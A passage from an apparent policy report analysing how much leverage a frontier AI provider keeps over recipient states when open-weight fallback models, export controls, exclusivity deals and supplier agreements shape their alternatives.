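A provider still has some leverage over a recipient between the two thresholds. A fallback worth 8 leaves a loss of 20, which would deter a state that stood to gain only 15 from breakout. The threat of that loss might also settle a smaller dispute, such as one over a delayed inspection. Switching costs add to the loss, so if moving to the fallback costs 10, even a recipient with a perfect replacement loses 10.

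### From months of lag to lost value

Researchers measure an open model's lag in months, while the thresholds are fractions of value. A simple assumption connects them. If the value of access to the newest model doubles every D months, a fallback that is L months behind is worth this fraction of the frontier:

f/b = 2^(−L/D)

| Lag in months (L) | Value doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
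|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| 8 | 40% | 63% | 79% |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 71% |

The critical fallback of 6 out of 10 corresponds to a lag of 0.74 × D, where D is the time value takes to double. If value doubles every 12 months, revocation stops deterring breakout once the lag is shorter than about 8.8 months. If it doubles every six months, the critical lag is 4.4 months. To reach the upper threshold of 95 percent of the frontier's value, a fallback can trail by only 27 days when D is 12 months, and by about two weeks when D is six months. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind at its release, would have been worth only 89 percent of the frontier with a D of 12 months.

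Measured lags range from two to ten months, which fall on both sides of the lower threshold, so the answer can depend on how researchers measure the lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which makes the fallback worth 79 percent at D = 12. But the same gap in capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A lag of that length makes the fallback worth 61 percent, almost exactly the critical value.

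The recipient's gain from breakout matters at least as much as how far its fallback trails the frontier. At D = 12, a recipient that would gain 20 from breakout keeps its promise unless its fallback is within 3.9 months of the frontier, while one that would gain 60 breaks out even if its fallback is 15 months behind.

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured D for a state. They also hold the yearly benefit at 10, although a doubling time suggests that it should grow. If it doubled every year, each year's loss would be 1.8 times the previous year's even after discounting, so the losses would add up without limit and the threat would deter any recipient whose fallback lagged at all. If the benefit instead grows by 5 percent a year and the gain from breakout stays the same, the critical fraction rises from 60 to 78 percent and the critical lag falls from 8.8 months to 4.3.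 Growing benefits therefore strengthen the threat, unless the gain from breakout grows at the same pace.

### How quickly users abandon an old model

The best data on ageing models come from the marketplace OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026 for 62 frontier models, those in the top tenth for capability at launch. After a first month in which customers were still adopting it, the typical frontier model lost half its share of spending within 12 weeks. A year later it had about 4 percent of that share left. The models had not changed, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

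Twelve weeks would be a bad estimate of D, however, because a falling share shows that buyers are leaving but not how much they would lose by staying. OpenRouter's customers can switch so easily that a small advantage can attract most of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. They expect businesses with carefully tested systems to switch more slowly, and a ministry probably resembles those businesses.

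Spending on the platform also rose about twelvefold over the same year, and the typical frontier model's revenue fell by only 8 percent, counting just the 28 models still on sale after a year. If "frontier" means the top tenth of each week's new releases, the fall was 39 percent. Still, customers kept paying for many old models even when better ones were available, which suggests that an old model's usefulness declines much more slowly than its market share.

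The differences between uses are more informative than the average. The last column below shows how much one extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share within each use, based on data up to May 2025.

| Use | Time for a frontier model's share to halve | Effect of more capability on share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | ×21 |
| Science | 15 weeks | ×6 |
| Finance | 19 weeks | ×9 |
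| Law | 22 weeks | ×5 |
| Trivia | 37 weeks | ×1.7 |
| Health | 38 weeks | ×5 |
| Translation | no measurable decline | ×6 |

Programmers leave an old model about four times as fast as people who ask about health do, so a provider would be wrong to use one value of D for everything a recipient does with AI.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks leave little room for improvement once they are done well. If a fallback model's translations are accurate and read naturally, a frontier model can add little, so losing access to it does little harm to translation work, even if it is far ahead on other tasks.

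*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts this idea in mathematical form. It compares a developer whose training spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so even the poorer developer's models improve. The paper calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if a gap remains.

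Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the limit and the richer one gets there first. A measure without a limit is usually mighty. Under fairly mild conditions, it is meek only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the effective compute used in training. With base-10 logarithms, raising C from a million to a trillion increases log(log C) only from 0.78 to 1.08.

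Chess shows how a ceiling works. Richer developers can keep building stronger chess programs, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat human players would lose nothing if the best programs disappeared.

Trivia looks like a task with a ceiling in the data from Zhang and colleagues, because old models keep their share for a long time and extra capability hardly matters. The evidence for translation is less clear. Frontier models did not lose share there, but up to May 2025 capability mattered about as much to translation users as to scientists. Adding later data brings the effect close to zero, but the later tables list only the 50 largest models for each use, which lowers the estimates for every task. Translation customers also kept adopting a new model for most of its first year, which could hide a decline. The "health" category covers questions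 sent through OpenRouter, not diagnosis in hospitals, so a health ministry would have to test its own cases.

Until the best models approach the maximum score on a task, a model that lags by months can perform much worse. Epoch AI tested whether models could work out the state of half-built IKEA furniture from photographs. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would have scored about 44 percent, just over half the leader's score. But the leader can gain only 20 more points. Once it nears 100 percent, open developers can catch up, and the provider then has no leverage on this task. As Fogelson and colleagues note, the gap on a measure with a maximum score typically widens before it narrows, and it may take a long time to narrow.

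Once a stored model reaches the ceiling on a task, it stops falling behind on that task, so the recipient doesn't need new releases. The recipient may not need many chips either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* describes companies that already behave as if their tasks had a ceiling. Once they find an open model that is good enough for a job, they keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive.

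A state that loses access may still be worse off even if the alternative is equally accurate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that downloadable models suit customers poorly if they need a supplier who is accountable for the product. A hospital that switches to an open model might get the same diagnoses but have no supplier to call or sue when one is wrong. The state could take on that responsibility itself or pay a local company to do so, so the loss is partly a switching cost.

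### Long tasks and contests

A small change in what a recipient wants from the same model can remove the ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, a goal that is limited because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, which has no such limit.

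The table shows why the two engineers would value a fallback differently. It assumes that the frontier model makes a fatal mistake in 0.1 percent of steps and the fallback in 0.2 percent, and that mistakes are independent.

| Steps that must all succeed | Frontier model succeeds | Fallback succeeds | Fallback relative to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 82% | 90% |
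| 1,000 | 37% | 14% | 37% |

In this example, the fallback is above the upper threshold of 95 percent for short tasks. It falls below the critical 60 percent at about 510 steps, so revocation would deter a recipient that mainly wanted to run longer projects. The same arithmetic applies to a bank that must stop every one of 1,000 attacks.

This may explain why the evidence on programming seems to conflict. Hua found that developers who lost Fable 5 got almost as many of their changes accepted as before, while Interconnects argues that people who depend on coding agents will always pay more for the best one. Hua's measure, the acceptance rate, has a ceiling, and the developers were already near it before Fable 5 was released. If better models mainly let people attempt larger projects, the acceptance rate could stay flat while the work became more valuable. But Interconnects also suspects that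 many companies are forcing these agents on employees who get little out of them, so high spending is weak evidence of high value.

In a contest, the value of a model depends on what the opponent has. One standard way to describe contests gives each player lottery tickets in proportion to their strength, then draws one ticket to decide the winner. Suppose a model's strength doubles every six months. Two opponents with frontier models each win half the time. If one of them has to use a fallback six months behind, it wins a third of the time, and with a fallback a year behind, a fifth. If both use the same open model, the chances are even again. A recipient that fears criminals with open models would therefore lose less from revocation than one that fears a neighbour with continued access to the provider's best models. When only the best performer wins, as in some competitions for contracts,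 even a slight lag can mean winning nothing.

In British and American cyber security tests in July 2026, how well Kimi K3 compared with the leading American models depended heavily on the measure. K3 completed 60 percent as many steps of a simulated network attack as those models did. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, however, it finished the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times, so K3's success rate was about 15 percent of theirs. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit, so on that measure it was no substitute at all. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer who lost access to those models would have lost less than the full difference.

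Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. This also gives a rough doubling time for cyber capability of about seven months, which puts the critical lag at just over five months. The best open model trailed by six to seven months on cyber tests in October, so the threat could still deter a recipient that cared only about cyber security. But the earlier model had completed hardly any steps, which makes rapid growth easy, and the number of attack steps is a crude measure of what a defender gains.

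Woodward and Rogoyski also give a reason to expect a smaller loss. Most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A recipient could probably offset much of a six-month lag by fixing these, though attackers with better models may eventually find ways into well-run systems too.

Most recipients would use AI for a mixture of these purposes. Suppose an open model replaces all the value of tasks with a ceiling, 63 percent of the value of ordinary work and 15 percent of the value of contests. If a state gets 6 of its 10 units of benefit from tasks with a ceiling, 3 from ordinary work and 1 from contests, its fallback is worth about 8, and the threat of revocation would not deter it. If it instead got 2 from tasks with a ceiling, 3 from ordinary work and 5 from contests, its fallback would be worth only about 4.6, and the threat would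 work, even with the same model, the same lag and the same total benefits.

### What a freeze would do

Several proposed agreements would halt or slow frontier development for both the provider and the recipient. If the frontier is frozen and open developers can keep releasing models up to that level, a fallback that was L months behind at the start of the freeze catches up L months later. The provider then has no leverage from controlling access to its models.

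The threat fails earlier, because a recipient can anticipate that the fallback will catch up. With a lag of eight months and D = 12, the recipient initially loses 3.7 a year from revocation. The rate falls to 2.1 four months into the freeze and to zero after eight months. The total loss is about 1.3, compared with 37 if the fallback had stayed eight months behind permanently. Even a fallback that began two years behind would limit the total loss to about 9. A recipient that expected open developers to catch up could therefore break out on the first day of the freeze and lose very little.

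Open developers might slow down once the frontier stopped producing new ideas to copy, though they could still study the frozen models and distill them as long as companies sold access. Catching up with an existing model is also easier than surpassing it. If open developers progressed at half their former speed, the total loss would only double, to 2.7.

Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a limit on training compute. Any given lag also matters less when the frontier advances more slowly. If the doubling time rose from 12 months to 36, a fallback that stayed eight months behind would be worth 86 percent of the frontier instead of 63 percent. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that, for capabilities with a ceiling, restrictions on chip exports delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently.

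Zhang and colleagues derive what would happen to market shares if every closed developer stopped improving its models while open-weight models kept advancing. Each closed model would lose share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the open models' market share times their rate of progress. With the paper's estimate of sensitivity, progress of one standard deviation a year and a hypothetical open share of 20 percent, a closed model would lose about 42 percent of its share in the first year. This scenario could describe a freeze that bound only closed companies. If open models had to stop at the same capability level, the losses would slow as open models approached it.

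Freezing open developers as well would keep the gap the same size. In the example, the loss would stay at 37, just short of the 40 needed to deter breakout.

A freeze could also make breakout more tempting just as the provider's leverage falls. A state that starts late normally has to catch up with an advancing frontier, but under a freeze the frontier would stay still, and the state could overtake every state that kept the agreement.

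The provider would still have some advantages to withdraw. Interconnects predicts that if models stopped becoming more intelligent, the leading companies would make them faster and more efficient, and would benefit from designing the model, software and hardware together. A recipient that could match the frozen model's capabilities, but only by using three times as many chips, would still lose something if the provider withdrew access. The supply of chips would then matter more than access to models.

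### Why the first alternative matters most

Lag describes the quality of one fallback. Another way to estimate the loss is to ask how much of a recipient's spending goes to the suppliers that would cut it off, and how easily other suppliers can take their place. Economists measure ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers reduce the quantity they buy from it by about σ percent relative to the other. When suppliers with a share s of spending disappear, the cost of getting the same service from those that remain is multiplied by:

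(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) use this expression in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* as part of their measure of the power of the United States and China over other countries. They set σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for everything else. The middle column shows a value in between.

| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
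|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2.4 | ×1.4 | ×1.1 |
| 80% | ×7.9 | ×2.2 | ×1.4 |
| 90% | ×19 | ×3.2 | ×1.6 |
| 95% | ×47 | ×4.5 | ×1.8 |
| 99% | ×370 | ×10 | ×2.5 |

The multiplier rises very steeply as the revocable AI's share of spending approaches 100 percent. At σ = 3, it falls from 10 to 3.2 when the alternative grows from 1 to 10 percent of spending, but only from 3.2 to 1.4 when the alternative grows from 10 to 50 percent.

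Clayton and colleagues define power as the loss a country's companies suffer after switching to the best remaining suppliers at home and abroad, which is close to what leverage means here. They find that American power depends heavily on finance, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a country buys from abroad, so a small rival could considerably weaken their power. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same three economists argue that an alternative with a 10 percent market share lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a dominant power's coercion. They add that the rival doesn't simply gain the lost power, because a supplier with 10 percent of the market is easy to replace.

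Russia is their main example. After the sanctions of 2014, it built its own interbank messaging system and made more use of China's. By one estimate, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and Russia also spent relatively less on foreign finance. Together these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, which may help explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. But the data are poor. Another source shows the share as nearly stable, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

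A provider can lose half its leverage and still have enough to deter breakout. Suppose a recipient has a fixed AI budget, and its benefits are proportional to the service it can buy. At σ = 3, a cost multiplier of 3.2 leaves the recipient with 32 percent of its former benefits, far below the critical 60 percent. Revocation stops deterring it only when alternative suppliers receive at least 36 percent of its spending. That threshold is 8 percent at σ = 6 and 67 percent at σ = 1.78. For the loss to become negligible at σ = 3, alternative suppliers would need about 90 percent. A rival's first tenth of the market can therefore reduce the provider's leverage more than any later tenth, yet still be too little to make breakout worthwhile.

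No reliable value of σ exists for AI models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent higher price goes with about 0.7 percent less use of a model, but the formula only works for values above 1. They think their estimate is probably too low, because expensive models often have advantages that benchmarks miss. Also, if customers were this insensitive to price, companies could have raised their prices profitably.

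Market share is a poor measure of how well open-weight models could replace a withdrawn supplier. The market-share formula assumes that a supplier's share reflects how useful its product is, and that the remaining suppliers can serve everybody without raising prices. A state that spends nothing on an open model today can put it on every government computer next year if it has the chips, so a model with a small share can still be a large fallback.

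With chips, the error is in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will supply about 4 percent of its and Nvidia's combined computing capacity produced in 2026. If a recipient divided its spending in that proportion, losing Nvidia would multiply its costs by about five at σ = 3. The true figure would be higher because Huawei's chips are already scarce. If Huawei's share rose to about 14 percent and Huawei could meet the extra demand, the multiplier would fall to 2.7.

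That steep fall gives a provider good reason to worry about a rival that still looks unimportant. *The Great Game* (2026), also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, models two great powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. Each must weigh the profit from selling to its rival against the power those sales help the rival gain over the other countries.

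## Can providers close off the alternatives, and at what price?

A provider that worries about its recipients' alternatives can forbid them to deal with its rivals, restrict what other suppliers offer, make a pact with those suppliers, or give benefits that are hard to find elsewhere. Governments have already tried exclusive deals and export controls, but a pact among the main AI suppliers has only been proposed. Each of these measures has drawbacks for the provider. Several also leave the recipient worse off, so it may ask for more in return or refuse the deal.

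### Membership of one bloc only

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*, the letter would tell them they could not combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that members would get access to investment opportunities closed to everyone else, and would lose that access if they joined the Chinese framework.

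Reuters could not find out when the State Department meant to send the letter, or whether it would change the text first. By October the department had publicly taken much the same position, telling Chan and Tang that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" lets Washington decide how much contact with China is too much. Kazakhstan, the only country in both groups, still belonged to both on 22 October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, and Singapore was considering joining China's.

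Resigning from the Chinese organisation would barely weaken Kazakhstan's fallback, because non-members can also download Kimi K3. The technology Kazakhstan has installed matters more. RUSI reports that both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and that the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The government plans to put 100,000 Nvidia chips in its new data centre valley. Washington therefore has strong leverage over Kazakhstan's future computing capacity, whether or not the country signs an exclusivity clause. It has little leverage over the two main Kazakh-language models, because their developers built them on weights that Meta published.

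An exclusivity clause has more effect if it stops the recipient from signing contracts with the rival, installing its equipment and training staff to use it, because these steps shorten the wait for a replacement. In the earlier example, the benefits are 10 a year and the temptation is 40. If the clause lowers the chance of finding a full replacement from one in four each year to one in ten, the loss from revocation rises from 31 to 53, which is enough to deter breakout.

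But the recipient also gives up the rival's cheap products for as long as it complies. If giving them up costs 1 a year, compliance is worth 10 less in present value, the net loss from leaving is about 43, and the threat still works. If it costs 2 a year, the net loss is about 33 and the threat fails, unless the provider adds benefits to make up for the products the clause rules out.

### G42 and Huawei

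The best-documented exclusive deal in AI involves G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. Within weeks G42 announced it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*).

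Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, requiring the two companies to follow American and international rules on trade and security. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it replaced Huawei.

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* gives an idea of the price. G42 told visiting American researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 to $2 billion, more than Microsoft had invested. One of its representatives admitted, however, that much of the hardware had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. In late 2024 the US government reportedly approved exports of Nvidia chips to a data centre that Microsoft operates in the Emirates.

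Throwing equipment away is a stronger commitment than signing a declaration, because G42 would have to buy it again and Huawei has few chips to spare. But the Emirates kept other ties to China. G42's holdings in Chinese companies reportedly went to Lunate, an investment firm that the same national security adviser oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which as of 2021 owned 40 percent of the developer that builds Microsoft's Emirati data centres, kept working with Huawei. China has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment, but it made no public complaint this time, and CSIS suggests the two governments may have had a quiet understanding. These findings rest partly on what G42, Microsoft and Emirati officials told the researchers, and the UAE embassy helped arrange some of the meetings.

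G42 promised to drop Chinese suppliers and protect American technology, but it did not promise to refrain from developing frontier AI. American chips were the main attraction for G42, which wanted 10 to 100 times as much data-centre capacity as its agreement with Microsoft provided. A provider that supplies chips in exchange for exclusivity reduces the value of the recipient's fallback but also gives the recipient what it would need for breakout. The risk of breakout is smaller if the provider's own company runs the data centre, as Microsoft did here.

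### China's draft export controls

A provider that cannot keep recipients away from a rival may hope that the rival will sell less. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that the discussions covered open models as well as closed ones (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). In May, a panel of Chinese legal experts had proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive frontier models.

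On 16 October China's government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe how the proposal would treat different ways of supplying a model abroad.

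| How the foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No control |
| As a small model that runs on the user's device | No control |
| From a Chinese company's own cloud centre abroad | Easier licensing |
| Installed locally abroad | May need a licence |
| As a new open-source export | Easier licensing, possibly automatic |
| As a copy of a model already published | No control |
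| As a "core" model trained on key sensitive national data | Banned |

One reason the ministry gave was misuse, including AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to register the listed transfers from the day of the announcement, and public consultation ran until 15 November.

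The position of open-weight models is the least settled part. A model enters the public domain when its developer publishes it, so the exemption for public technology clearly protects Kimi K3, which is already published, but may not protect the act of publishing its successor. Even if licences are granted automatically, requiring them lets officials refuse later. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing can stop such releases but has not decided whether to. Beijing evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but thinks a model that threatened Chinese computer systems might.

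China also gains from publishing models. Webster mentions goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services and pressure on American companies' high prices. Publishing helps start-ups attract investors and staff, and it lets others run the models for users whom the start-ups have too few chips to serve. American chip controls cause much of this shortage. They make it harder for Chinese companies to sell access from their own servers, and so may have encouraged them to give away models that the United States can never recall.

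The draft would push foreign users from downloaded copies towards servers that Chinese companies control. A recipient cut off by the United States might find the Chinese model just as good, but Beijing could take it away. That would help the United States only if Beijing were willing to cut off a state that Washington wants to punish. Either way, it would increase China's leverage over its customers.

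### American limits on chips and models

The US Commerce Department has tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips outside China. It first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It then softened the wording in guidance issued in May 2025, warning that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission could be a violation, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries took a risk whichever government it obeyed. The guidance would have less effect on a state that had already lost American chips and models, since it would have little more to lose. So far, Huawei's shortage of chips has probably limited foreign use of Ascend more than the guidance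 has.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

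The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, enough to run 23 copies of Kimi K3 on 32 chips each. A Chinese company could still use rented American chips to rescue a small state if it and other Chinese customers stayed below the threshold at that data centre and any linked to it. A larger rescue would depend on chips in China, or on Huawei.

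The rule also means that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all potential recipients, now need American licences for advanced chips, because Washington fears that some would end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. Governments in these countries might reasonably conclude that their access to chips depends on a rivalry they have no part in. The rule may therefore give them a new reason to want an alternative supplier, even as it weakens China's ability to be one.

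American proposals against Chinese models would do less to weaken a foreign government's fallback. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and a bipartisan bill from that June, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep it out of federal agencies. Neither would stop a foreign ministry from running a Chinese model on its own machines. A ban on hosting Chinese models could affect foreign customers that rent them from American cloud companies, but a provider doesn't need a general ban to cut off one recipient. It can order those companies to close the recipient's accounts when it revokes everything else.

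Restrictions on open models also have powerful opponents in the United States. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control", but argue that a ban would be the wrong response. The November rule then formally abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for certain model weights.

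### Downloaded copies after releases stop

Export controls can't recall a model that has already been downloaded, but controls on new releases may still be useful, because the value of a downloaded copy depends on how quickly it becomes outdated.

Suppose, as before, that access to the newest model doubles in value every 12 months relative to access to an unchanged model, and that the benefit of frontier access stays at 10 a year. The table shows the recipient's total loss, in today's terms, if it breaks out now.

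| What happens to open-weight models | Fallback in the first year | Total loss from revocation |
|---|---|---|
| New ones keep appearing, three months behind the frontier | 8.4 | 16 |
| Chinese releases stop, and American ones stay 175 days behind | 7.2 | 28 |
| All releases stop, and the recipient keeps a copy that is three months behind | 8.4, halving each year | 85 |
| All releases stop, but 6 of the 10 units come from tasks with a ceiling | 9.4, falling towards 6 | 34 |

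When the temptation is 40, the threat fails if open developers keep releasing models but works if they all stop. The recipient would still have a copy almost as good as the frontier, but it can foresee how quickly that copy will fall behind. A provider can therefore gain far more from stopping future releases than one would expect from the quality of existing copies.

The second row shows why one country cannot close off the alternatives alone. The 175-day lag is that of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model at the start of December. If Beijing stopped all Chinese releases tomorrow, recipients could switch to Ergo and its successors, and the loss would still be too small to deter breakout. Another possible source is France's Mistral, whose October model outperformed some advanced Chinese ones, according to Chan and Tang. To restore its leverage, the American government would have to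 restrain its own companies too, against the wishes of many of those that signed the July letter.

A complete stop also would not work against every recipient. In the last row, the stored copy permanently replaces the benefits from tasks with a ceiling, such as routine paperwork. The recipient loses 34, slightly less than the provider requires. The loss would be larger if the copy did those tasks worse than expected, or if the recipient found new uses for AI that needed better models.

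### An agreement among suppliers

If every important supplier has to cooperate, a treaty is the natural solution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. The paper therefore proposes a coalition, led by both countries, that would stop its members from training more capable models and keep chips and chip-making equipment from states outside it. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose economic sanctions on those that still refused to join.

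The treaty would control fallbacks as well as breakout. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The 32 H100s that Hyperstack used for Kimi K3 would exceed this limit. A state could still run a single copy of K3 unmonitored on 16 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same processing power, and so would be just within the limit. But a service for its whole government would need a monitored data centre. Inspectors would then know what the state had prepared, and the coalition could refuse it replacement chips.

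Such a treaty would also restrain developers of open models by capping new training runs at 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. But the cap would stop providers from training more advanced models too, and as the earlier freeze example showed, a fallback loses little value when nothing better replaces the provider's models. The coalition would therefore have to rely mainly on chips and on sanctions outside AI.

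Finke considers a less favourable case, in which China and the NATO countries sign but cannot switch off one another's data centres. They would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. If a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking them, they might have legal grounds to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is how long the fastest large data centre so far took to build. Such a short period may be necessary, but it also means a recipient could expect a suppliers' pact to end soon after a serious competitor appeared outside it.

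Each supplier also has a reason to cheat. Suppose China values an agreement with the United States at 1 a year because it keeps frontier AI out of other countries. Suppose also that supplying a state the United States has cut off would immediately bring China contracts and influence worth 6, but end the agreement from the following year. China would lose 9 in today's terms, so it would hold back. If it valued the agreement at only 0.5 a year, it would lose 4.5 and supply the state. Even at the higher value, it would cheat if two such states asked for help at once, because it would gain 12. Secrecy makes cheating more tempting, since a supplier that could serve the state through an intermediary might collect the gain and keep the agreement too.

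Such a pact would work better for chips than for models, because very few companies make chips and they have to be physically delivered. A single company that publishes its model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others.

There are some signs that the United States and China could cooperate. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, and both governments worry about models that can attack computer systems. Washington and Moscow shared enough interests to run the Nuclear Suppliers Group together during the Cold War. But the United States is also pressing countries to choose a bloc, hoping to deprive China of resources for its AI industry. Beijing has little reason to help enforce American bargains while that campaign targets it. Washington may have to choose between winning recipients away from China and persuading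 China not to supply them if the United States cuts them off.

### Benefits that are harder to replace

A provider can leave the alternatives alone and change what it offers. Some benefits have much poorer substitutes than access to models.

| Benefit | Could an open model replace it? | Could a rival power replace it? | Main difficulty for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier models | Mostly, for many tasks | Yes, with models some months behind | The fallback is already good |
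| Rented compute | No, since an open model needs compute too | Only partly while Chinese chips are scarce | The recipient could use it for breakout |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | No | Only partly | The provider can stop new deliveries but not recall old ones |
| Shares in AI profits | No | Yes, if the rival is willing to pay | Competition from open models may reduce the profits |
| Security guarantees | No | Seldom, and perhaps not quickly | The provider may not want to withdraw them |

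Rented compute is the benefit best suited to a threat of withdrawal, because the provider can switch it off, good open models make it more valuable, and Huawei has few chips to offer in its place. If the machines stay in the provider's country, the provider can also watch for signs that the recipient is training a frontier model. But many governments want data centres in their own countries, where the provider has less control.

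A rival could match a profit share for one state it particularly wanted, but matching it for many would be expensive. The payments also depend on the profits of the provider's companies. If open models force OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices, a state with a share of their profits would lose part of its reward for restraint even if it had kept its promises.

The mix of benefits in a package can matter more than its total value. Suppose a provider offers hosted models worth 10 a year, and a fallback could replace 80 percent of that value. If the provider revoked access, the recipient would lose 2 a year, or 20 in today's terms. Now suppose the package instead contains hosted models worth 4 (80 percent replaceable), rented compute worth 4 (30 percent) and a profit share worth 2 (50 percent). It is still worth 10 a year, but the fallback is worth only 5.4. The recipient would therefore lose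 4.6 a year, or 46 in today's terms, which is enough to deter a temptation of 40. These percentages are invented, but the gain from mixing benefits does not depend on their exact values.

A security guarantee could add a great deal to the recipient's loss, as the earlier nuclear cases suggest. But a provider would hesitate to abandon an ally, especially one facing a hostile neighbour, over a research programme. With a loss of 46, the threat deters the recipient only if it believes the chance of revocation is at least 87 percent. A guarantee that made the whole package harder to revoke could therefore weaken the threat. The provider can avoid this by keeping the alliance out of the bargain and revoking only the AI benefits, but then the guarantee adds no leverage.

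### The case for leaving recipients a fallback

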